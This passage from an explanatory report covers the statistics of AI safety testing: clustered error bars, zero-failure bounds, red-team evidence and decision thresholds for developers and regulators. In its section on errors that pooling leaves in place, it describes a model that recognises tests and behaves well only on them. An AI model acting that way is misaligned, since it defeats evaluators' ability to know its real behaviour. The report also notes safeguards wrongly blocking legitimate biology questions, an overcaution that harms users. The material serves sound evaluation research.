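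*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less reliable test scores become when problems share templates. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers generated from templates by changing names and numbers. Each simulated test had 100 problems. When every problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one test to the next. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

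Clustered methods don't fully solve this when there are few clusters. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates from the test to see how much the score changes. With 10 templates, 85% of its intervals contained the true score. Qiu also tried it on groups of 40 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects and never when they came from one, because resampling a single project always gives the same score.

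Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot on different questions or the published results of earlier models, and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%. Like the method van Zwet and colleagues used for a single trial, it depends on whether the borrowed data are comparable. It worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which matters when an attacker can keep trying. With 10 templates, coverage for that measure was only 76%.

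Overlap is probably a common problem in published results. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting them would make the intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Which error bars work for small tests?

Miller recommends the usual standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual results. For a pass rate p̂ on n questions, the 95% interval is:

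p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same test. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but the figures in it imply a half.)

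Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for the bell curve to be a good approximation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

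They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. The Wilson formula, with z = 1.96, is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here is how the three compare for a test with 20 prompts.

| Harmful answers | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |
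| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |

The choice hardly matters near 50%. A coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is also tolerable, but it is an average over all success rates, and safety tests often look for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and a tester runs 100, the ordinary interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, because in 37% of such tests the model never misbehaves and the interval shrinks to exactly zero. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time.

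Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached the right coverage at every size. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model used as priors. In other simulations where the priors didn't match, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum sample size for using the central limit theorem, because the size needed depends on the context.

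Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider range of methods on samples of 15 to 100 items and built the best ones into the software package evalstats. The simulations covered pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and five-point ratings, using both invented distributions and random subsets of real benchmark results. For a single pass rate, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval. Bootstrap intervals, which many researchers use for small samples, were too narrow in almost every setting. For pass-or-fail comparisons of two models on the same items, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

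Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about those paired comparisons, finding that their Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items and that a simple formula from Bonett and Price has better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. The formula counts the items that only the first model got right and the items that only the second got right, adds one to each count, then calculates an ordinary confidence interval. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off that Arawjo based loosely on the simulations.

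These disputes are about how wide an interval should be when the items are independent. For most small tests, wrongly assuming independence causes larger errors than choosing the wrong formula. In Qiu's experiment, drawing 100 problems from 10 templates more than tripled the typical error. The Wilson and ordinary intervals for 100 items differ in width by only a few percent, unless the score is near 0 or 100%.

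### Graders as a source of error

A person or another model has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Researchers often use a language model as the judge, check it against a few human ratings, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce false findings even when the judge and the people agree closely. With five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a slight bias toward longer answers can produce a statistically significant difference between two equally good models.

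Arawjo's solution, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample

Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 outputs as harmful. People then check 100 of the 1,000 at random and flag 9, while the judge flagged 12 of the same 100. The corrected rate is 12% minus 3 percentage points, or 9%. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on only 100 human ratings, so the other 900 outputs narrow the interval less than one might expect. If the judge's scores explain 40% of the variation in human ratings, Arawjo estimates that using the judge is about as informative as having 1.5 times as many human ratings.

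Human graders disagree too, which can make repeats more valuable than the design effect implies. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two models on subjective tasks, such as rating how toxic a comment is. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item for fewer items was sometimes better.

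This doesn't contradict the table of prompts and outputs above. Homan and colleagues scored each model by how close it came to the average human rating, so noise in that average made every score less precise. They also compared two models on the same items, which removes much of the variation between items. A tester still needs more prompts to estimate how often a clearly defined failure occurs across new situations.

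### HiBayES and its claim about small samples

The UK AI Security Institute's answer to small, clustered tests is a hierarchical Bayesian model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, apply partial pooling to groups of questions, or domains, in the way that the earlier example applied it to trials. For a model with kⱼ correct answers out of nⱼ in domain j, their simplest version is roughly:

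kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ = θⱼ, where θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

Here μ is the overall average, with a prior centred on a 50% success rate, and σ is how much the domains differ. Larger versions add levels for subdomains, tasks, difficulty and how much reasoning the AI model does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that models of this kind give the same variance as Miller's clustered formula if questions are equally correlated in every cluster. If questions are far more repetitive in some passages than in others, Miller's formula reflects that directly, while the simple hierarchical model uses one average correlation.

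The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement gives cost as a reason for small samples, since a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau and colleagues say that their framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods fail. They offer three worked examples:

| Example | Data |
|---|---|
| One model on two domains | 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions |
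| Two models on four benchmarks | 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark |
| Four models on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks | 165 tasks, about 10 repeats of each, 11,650 results in total |

None of them tests the claim. The first two have hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark. GAIA has few results for each task, but it has 165 tasks in all, and nobody knows the true success rates, so the estimates can't be checked against them. A better test would hide most of a large dataset, estimate the scores from 15 questions per domain, and compare the estimates with the full results.

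In the first example, HiBayES gives 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Ordinary 95% intervals from the same counts would be nearly the same, at about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say conventional error bars are overconfident because they are much narrower, but those error bars show one standard error, not a 95% interval.

The prior for σ barely matters with so many questions, but with only 20 it nearly determines the answer. A scale of 0.1 on the log-odds means expecting domains to differ by only a few percentage points. Suppose a model gets 10 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions right. Under these priors, the estimates would be about 65% and 67%, instead of the observed 50% and 85%. With a scale of 1, they would stay roughly 20 points apart. The two domains in Luettgau and colleagues' data differed by 37 points,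 so the estimates of 65% and 67%, though stable, would probably be wrong.

Analysts also need to choose the prior for the average carefully in safety tests. Under a standard normal prior on the log-odds, the most likely failure rate for a model that gave no harmful answers in 20 prompts would be about 11%. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to state their priors and check what results they imply before fitting the model. An analyst would need a different prior for dangerous behaviour that probably occurs less than once in a hundred prompts.

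*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, including on reduced amounts of data. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap estimates. This comparison is better evidence than the original examples. But an estimate that depends mostly on the prior will also change little when data are removed, so stability alone doesn't establish accuracy.

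In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this rule is risky with small samples. Suppose one model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, with an interval of about 47% to 53%, and another gets 9 of 20 right, with an interval of about 26% to 66%. Under this rule, they would count as equal, though the second could be 20 points worse. In a proper equivalence test, researchers set the largest acceptable difference beforehand.

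HiBayES is most convincing on the GAIA data. The models usually either solved a task on every attempt or failed every time, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each task its own success rate. This fitted the data better than assuming that similar tasks shared a rate. Results like these are highly correlated within tasks. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, the 1,650 results from ten attempts at each of 165 tasks would be worth about 200 independent results.

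### When nothing bad happens

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. If a model fails on a proportion p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 60 trials therefore gives a limit of about 5%, and zero in 300 gives about 1%.

Suppose a tester runs five test sets of 60 prompts each and finds no failures. Taken separately, each set gives an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate. Pooling them as zero failures in 300 prompts lowers the limit to 1%, but this limit applies to the average failure rate across the five sets. It holds even if the rates differ. For a given average, 300 clean results are most likely when all five rates are equal, so any differences make the 1% limit more cautious.

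The 1% limit from the pooled result doesn't apply to each set separately. A model that failed 4.9% of the time on prompts about computer attacks and never on the other four topics would have an average failure rate just under 1%. If most real users with bad intentions asked about computer attacks, that average would understate how often the model fails with them.

The 300 trials must also be independent, come from the same version of the model under the same settings, and include every set the tester ran. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 60 prompts has a 55% chance of producing no failures. A tester who ran ten sets would have a 73% chance of getting at least five with no failures, and could then report only those five, as zero failures in 300 trials.

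Repeated outputs cause the most serious mistakes here. With 20 prompts and 50 outputs each, all clean, the upper limit depends heavily on what the tester assumes:

| Assumption | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs are independent | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with a failure rate for each prompt | 3.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5, using the effective sample size of 39 | 7.4% |
| Each prompt always gives the same result | 14% |

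The second row uses a beta-binomial model, in which every prompt has its own failure rate. Its limit is lower than the third row's because the third row uses an effective sample size, which describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide when there are no failures. A test with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster, so the tester needs other tests to determine which row is right.

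Counting prompts in one place and outputs in another makes a result hard to interpret even when there are failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts had between one and five, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

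### How much evidence a clean test provides

Kaur argues against both people who treat a clean test as proof of safety and people who consider such tests worthless. The argument uses likelihood ratios. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio for a high failure rate p against a lower rate q is:

[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]ⁿ

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. No failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would favour the lower rate by 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. The next table shows how many prompts Kaur calculates a tester would need.

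| Failure rate | Prompts for a model with this rate to have under a 5% chance of passing cleanly | Prompts for a clean run to favour half this rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that a tester could realistically run at most 100,000 prompts and concludes that ordinary tests can't show that the rarest failures are absent. How rare a failure the tests can rule out depends on that limit and on how much evidence the reader wants, but ruling out failures ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts regardless.

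The same tests look much weaker if the reader requires a significant difference between two models, because showing that one model's failure rate is lower than another's takes far more data than showing that it is low. With 520 prompts per model, Kaur estimates about 23% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, close to the 21% power of a toy trial. Reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts per model.

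Kaur's claim that AdvBench is large enough for all the standards in the first row of the table assumes that its 520 prompts are independent. If the prompts came in families of ten similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1, a clean run would favour the lower rate by about 6 to 1, below the 10-to-1 standard. Kaur discusses clustering of this size but doesn't apply it to the claim about AdvBench.

Kaur also says that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is correct but easy to misread, because it compares two reassuring results. One failure in 520 prompts is a rate of about 0.2%, closer to 0.5% than to 1%, so it also favours the safer hypothesis, by about 7 to 1. A clean run still can't cancel out a failure found in another test. A single reproducible example proves that the model can produce something dangerous, and no number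 of clean runs can prove that it never will.

### Which gaps more data can close

Kaur sets three requirements for a test to support a claim about real use. The sample must be large enough, the prompts must represent the situations where people will use the model, and good behaviour on those prompts must carry over to new versions of the same request. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps only with the first requirement.

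A model could answer a million test prompts without a failure and still behave badly on a kind of prompt that the test leaves out. To see how much current tests differ from real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were over three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions.

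Kaur acknowledges that this comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most chatbot users ask about ordinary things, so a set of harmful requests should differ from their questions. The set needs to resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

Testers can close some of this gap by collecting different data rather than more of the same. If they try many kinds of attack, such as role-play, translation and encoded text, they can treat each kind as a cluster and estimate how much the failure rate varies between kinds. The interval for a new kind then depends mainly on how many kinds they tried. But attackers look for whichever method works rather than choosing at random, so the average failure rate over known attacks may be far below the rate for the next one.

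Tests in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last answer can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a campaign of such attempts that would draw out dangerous behaviour 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. If one campaign drew out no dangerous behaviour, the result would favour the acceptable model by 9 to 1. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts from a fixed list with no failures, when the failure rate in question is 0.1%. The whole campaign is one trial, even if the expert makes 100 attempts, each building on the last. Counting those attempts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

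Kaur chose those percentages to illustrate the calculation, and real ones are hard to obtain. A tester can estimate the first percentage with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating the second requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find.

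### Errors that pooling leaves in place

Weak elicitation means the tester fails to bring out something the model can do, perhaps because of poor prompts, missing tools or too little time. If the procedure in Kaur's example worked on only 30% of unsafe models instead of 90%, a failed campaign would favour the conclusion that the model is acceptable by 1.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Pooling multiplies the error when every campaign shares it, so a tester who ran five such campaigns and still assumed 90% would claim odds of about 59,000 to 1, when the correct figure is about 3.5 to 1.

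Unrepresentative prompts are a shared bias too. A hierarchical model can't detect it, since it estimates variation only between the domains in the test.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well on them. Zero failures in 300 prompts would still give a limit of 1% for the whole test, but only about 30 of the prompts would show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit for those is about 10%. If the model recognises every prompt, the results give no limit on its behaviour elsewhere. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy for the whole test, the prompts are far from independent, and thousands of clean answers may be evidence of only one decision.

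A positive control can fail for the same reason. If the control model doesn't recognise tests and the new model does, the procedure will look more reliable than it is. Comparing a model's behaviour on obvious tests with its behaviour on prompts taken from real use might reveal the difference, but simply running more prompts won't.

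## How strong must the evidence be before a developer or regulator acts?

A developer that has pooled several uplift trials still has to decide whether to add safeguards, delay a release or do nothing. The decision depends on how probable an effect is, how large an effect must be to matter, and how probable an effect of that size must be to justify safeguards or a delay.

Whether AI helps at all and whether it helps enough to cause concern are separate questions. In the toy trials, assuming a flat prior and the same effect in every trial, the probability that AI helps at all is over 99%. But if only a benefit of at least 15 points would cause concern, the probability of a benefit that large is 9%.

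| Smallest benefit that matters (points) | Flat prior | Sceptical prior | Flat prior, possible shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any above 0 | over 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 89% | 31% | 78% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 15 | 9% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 5% |

The sceptical reader was 95% sure beforehand that the effect was within 6 points of zero. The last column allows for a bias with a standard deviation of 5 points that is common to all five trials.

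The same problem arises with real data. Hong and colleagues' model of five laboratory tasks gives about an 85% probability that AI helps novices with a typical task, but only about 14% that it more than doubles their success rate. The probability of a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, is close to zero. A finding that AI probably helps is therefore a poor guide to action until someone specifies how much help would be dangerous.

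OpenAI faced this question in its 2024 study of GPT-4. It treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, although in principle only a 10 meant that a plan would work. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8, but none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would change as laboratory services became easier to obtain.

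### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the effect is large enough to matter. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when the effect is too small to matter. C_miss is the cost of a miss, which means failing to act when the effect is large enough. The expected costs are:

acting: (1 − p) × C_false

not acting: p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

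p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

C_miss includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, so a weaker safeguard requires stronger evidence. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but the available safeguard would stop only half of that harm, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 10% to about 18%.

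Requiring statistical significance also implies a threshold for action. With a flat prior, a result that just reaches a two-sided p = 0.05 in the harmful direction means a 97.5% probability that the effect is harmful. If a harmful effect of any size would matter, someone who acts only on significant results treats a false alarm as 39 times as bad as a miss.

Extra uncertainty can make a result less statistically significant and still strengthen the case for acting. In the previous table, allowing for shared bias raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.12, but it also raises the probability of a benefit of at least 15 points from 9% to 20%, because the true effect could be larger than the trials suggest as well as smaller. With a 10% bar, the developer should now act. That conclusion depends on the flat prior. For a reader who was 95% sure beforehand that the effect was within 20 points of zero,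 the probability rises only from 4% to 7%, which is still below the bar.

The rule also assumes, for simplicity, that every effect above the cut-off is equally harmful. If harm rises in proportion to the effect, the decision depends on the average effect, which is 9.8 points with or without the allowance for bias. If harm rises faster than that, small probabilities of large effects deserve more weight.

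### When a decision can be undone

Suppose an unnecessary safeguard does 1 unit of harm every six months, and leaving it off a dangerous model does 9. If the developer can change its mind every six months, the safeguard is justified when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back. If the harm would continue for five years, leaving the safeguard off a dangerous model does 90 units of harm, and the threshold falls to about 1%.

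An irreversible precaution instead raises the bar for acting. If the developer had to keep the safeguard for five years but could correct a miss after six months, a false alarm would cause a loss of 10 units and a miss a loss of 9, so the bar would be 53%.

Waiting for another trial is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the probability of a harmful effect is 20% and the costs are again 1 and 9. The expected cost is 0.8 units for acting and 1.8 for not acting. If the developer follows the result of a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected cost falls to 0.4, not counting the cost of waiting. A significant result would raise the probability to 80%, and a non-significant one would lower it to 5%, which is below the 10% threshold for acting. Until the result is in, the rule favours keeping the safeguard on, since 20% is above the threshold.

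Checking a toy trial only for statistical significance wouldn't help the developer decide. If the possible harmful effect is 10 percentage points, the trial has 21% power. A significant result would raise the probability of that effect from 20% to 51%, and a non-significant one would lower it to 17%, but the developer should act in either case. A reader could learn more from the actual numbers. If 8 of 50 people succeeded with AI and 10 of 50 without it, the probability of a 10-point effect would fall from 20% to about 5%.

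### Should safety tests tolerate more false alarms?

OpenAI argued in its 2024 report that false negatives are "potentially much more costly" than false positives when the question is whether a model is dangerous. It wanted its study to act as a tripwire that would signal the need for caution and more testing, and a study that misses real dangers can't do that reliably.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argues that because no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should, for example, want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

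*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses the choice of significance threshold in studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, which lead to too much regulation, but increases false negatives, which lead to too little. Larger studies reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats per dose, researchers couldn't detect a chemical that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Regulators could then mistake a dose with no significant effect for a safe one. Because researchers usually test doses a factor of ten apart, this mistake could put the official safe dose at least ten times too high.

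These arguments support a lower bar when missing a real danger would do serious harm, but they don't show that a lower bar is always better, because false alarms do harm too. Safeguards that block dangerous biology questions sometimes block legitimate ones, and this matters more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. False alarms can also damage credibility. If a developer always acts when the probability of danger is exactly 10%, and its probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten of its alarms will be false. That may be the right policy, but people who don't understand it may start ignoring the alarms.

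A low threshold is also easier to reach through selective pooling. A reader who starts with a 5% probability of a harmful effect needs a Bayes factor of about 2 to reach 10%. If researchers publish only the trials in which AI users did better, four very small trials of an AI that gives no help would typically produce that factor. Publishing only the trials in which AI users did not do better could just as easily keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

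### Do the stakes belong in the estimate?

In reply to Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists' job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate monkeys but too low to vaccinate children. A scientist who simply "accepts" that the vaccine is safe leaves out the probability, which each user needs to decide whether to use it.

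Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that the probability is 20% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 20%, which requires another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this kind of objection unpersuasive, because an analyst can average uncertainty about a probability into the probability itself. An analyst who thinks 10% and 30% are equally plausible can report 20% and add that new data could easily change it.

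Douglas's stronger objection is that researchers make many choices before they calculate any probability. Three groups of experts examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last group, seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless makes the chemical being tested look safer, and decision-makers may never learn that the pathologist made a choice. Uplift trials involve similar judgements when graders score a borderline answer or researchers decide which absent participants to exclude.

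MacGillivray proposes analysing the data in several reasonable ways, reporting how the result changes, and considering values in a separate, explicit decision analysis. He also asks what authority scientists have to decide for everyone else which errors are worse.

In pooled safety studies, keeping the stakes out of the estimate also prevents double counting. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 8%, but a cautious analyst reports 20% because missing a real problem would be so harmful. A regulator with a 10% threshold will then act, although the threshold already accounts for that harm. An analyst worried about false alarms could cause the opposite error by reporting too low a probability. Douglas is right that researchers must make some judgements before the decision-maker sees the results, but they can often fix these before seeing the data, or show how the results change under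 the alternatives.

### Making the developer rule out harm

With an ordinary significance test, a developer can get a reassuring result simply by running a trial that is too small. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the harmful effect is at least as large as some stated margin, and the developer has to reject it. In the usual version, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit:

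upper limit = estimate + 1.645 × standard error

In a non-inferiority test, the model passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on the effect (one-sided) is below the margin. An equivalence test adds a lower limit, so the developer must rule out large effects in both directions. With a flat prior, a model that passes a non-inferiority test has a less than 5% probability of an effect above the margin. That threshold is appropriate when missing a harmful effect is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

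| Data | Estimate (points) | Upper limit (points) | Rules out 10 points? | Rules out 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 4 | 17.6 | No | Yes |
| Trial 2 | 6 | 19.8 | No | Yes |
| Trial 3 | 10 | 24.1 | No | No |
| Trial 4 | 14 | 28.4 | No | No |
| Trial 5 | 16 | 30.5 | No | No |
| All five pooled | 9.8 | 16.1 | No | Yes |

Trial 3 is inconclusive on both kinds of test because it neither shows that AI helps nor rules out a benefit of 20 points. The pooled data show that AI probably helps, but probably by less than 20 points. Pooling therefore makes the model look more dangerous in a test for any effect and safer in a test with a 20-point margin.

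A small trial usually fails a non-inferiority test even if the model is harmless. If 10 of 50 people succeed in each group, the upper confidence limit on the AI's effect is 13 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a 10-point effect. With a 10-point margin, a model with no effect would pass only about 35% of the time. The developer would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of passing, and nearly 800 with a 5-point margin. Pooling five trials with this same result would lower the upper limit to about 6 points, so pooling could provide reassurance that no single trial could.

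Regulators already use this approach for other products. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, which discusses genetically modified crops, calls it a "proof of safety" and says its advantage is that those who want to show a crop is safe have to run experiments with enough statistical power to do so.

Anything that hides a real difference makes it easier for a model to pass a non-inferiority trial, including participants who use the AI badly or ignore it. In OpenAI's study, a few people with access to GPT-4 never used it. If half of the people given AI ignored it, a real 20-point benefit would appear to be about 10 points. A non-inferiority trial therefore needs evidence that participants used the model well.

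An equivalence test can also show that a statistically significant effect is too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps or splits it among several copies. Gringras decided in advance that differences within a margin of 2 percentage points would be too small to matter. Two types of scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The study had more than 60,000 scored results, so both differences were statistically significant, but they were within the margin.

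### How a regulator weighs several kinds of evidence

Regulators often have to combine studies that can't be averaged. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) describes three steps. Assessors group similar evidence into "lines of evidence", weigh each piece and line, and then integrate the evidence to judge how well it supports each possible answer.

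Weighing the evidence means considering its reliability, relevance and consistency. Reliability covers bias and random error, so a small trial gets somewhat less weight but still counts as evidence. Relevance is how much a result would help answer the question if it were completely correct. For example, Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study gives clear evidence about answering questions but is less relevant to laboratory work.

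Hardy and colleagues also distinguish lines of evidence that could each answer the question alone from those that work only in combination. For example, two uplift trials of the same task could each answer the same question. A trial of what AI enables and an estimate of how many people would misuse it are complementary, because a risk assessment needs both, and strong evidence about one can't make up for not knowing the other.

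Their guidance separates the evidence from the threshold for acting on it. If several answers remain possible, assessors should report the whole range, with probabilities where they can. They should give a single answer only if decision-makers have agreed how much support is enough, since that involves managing risk as well as assessing it. This is close to Jeffrey's position.

EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023) applies the approach to pesticide field experiments, which are often small and noisy. It advises assessors not to rely entirely on statistical tests, and says that consistent results across several low-powered experiments may outweigh the inconclusive test results from each one. Assessors should record favourable differences as well as harmful ones, to help separate real effects from chance. They should also list the studies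 they considered unreliable, so readers can see whether classifying them differently would have changed the conclusion.

The guidance replaces ordinary significance tests with equivalence tests that start by assuming harm, and allows a honey bee colony to shrink by at most 10%. *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024) considers this reasonable when laboratory tests have already found a harmful effect, but raises doubts about applying it in the field. In a rough calculation where colony sizes typically vary by 25% and each group has 24 colonies, the upper limit on the loss is about 12% even when the two groups end up the same size. That is above the 10% allowed, so a harmless pesticide would usually fail the test.

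People can also argue for pooling to show that something is safe, as they did in an earlier dispute over neonicotinoid insecticides. EFSA had set aside field studies with too little replication and relied mainly on laboratory tests and studies of individual bees, so it could not exclude a risk. *Review of field and monitoring studies* objects that the field studies generally found no harm to colonies and that EFSA should have weighed them together. This objection is sound for studies that report a usable estimate and standard error, but a field trial with only one treated site provides no good measure of its uncertainty. Several such trials can be informative together only if their sites don't share a bias.

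The EFSA approach leaves assessors to judge how to combine lines of evidence. Neither document prescribes a method, and the options range from expert opinion to statistical models. Assessors who choose the method after seeing the results can therefore influence the conclusion, just as analysts can when they choose which trials to pool.

### Trials that take longer than a release

Until 2025, developers could rule out biological risks by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology tests, since such a model probably couldn't replace an expert's help. That year, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score doesn't prove that a model makes novices dangerous, but it means developers can't cite poor test performance as evidence that it doesn't.

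In a 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial with 153 novices, proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that developers can apply to each model in between. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and they launched four new leading models while his trial was running.

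A model released just after one of these trials began would be in use for about eight months before the next trial produced results. Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls. He excludes cases where the stakes are too high to wait. Under the decision rule, the proposal works only if the harm from a miss during those months is tolerable.

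He also distinguishes when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. Starting development should require less evidence, because preparing a safeguard doesn't block anyone's questions. If being caught without one would be 99 times as bad as preparing it unnecessarily, a developer should start once the probability of danger reaches 1%. Some safeguards take months to build, so waiting for a trial to confirm the danger would be too late.

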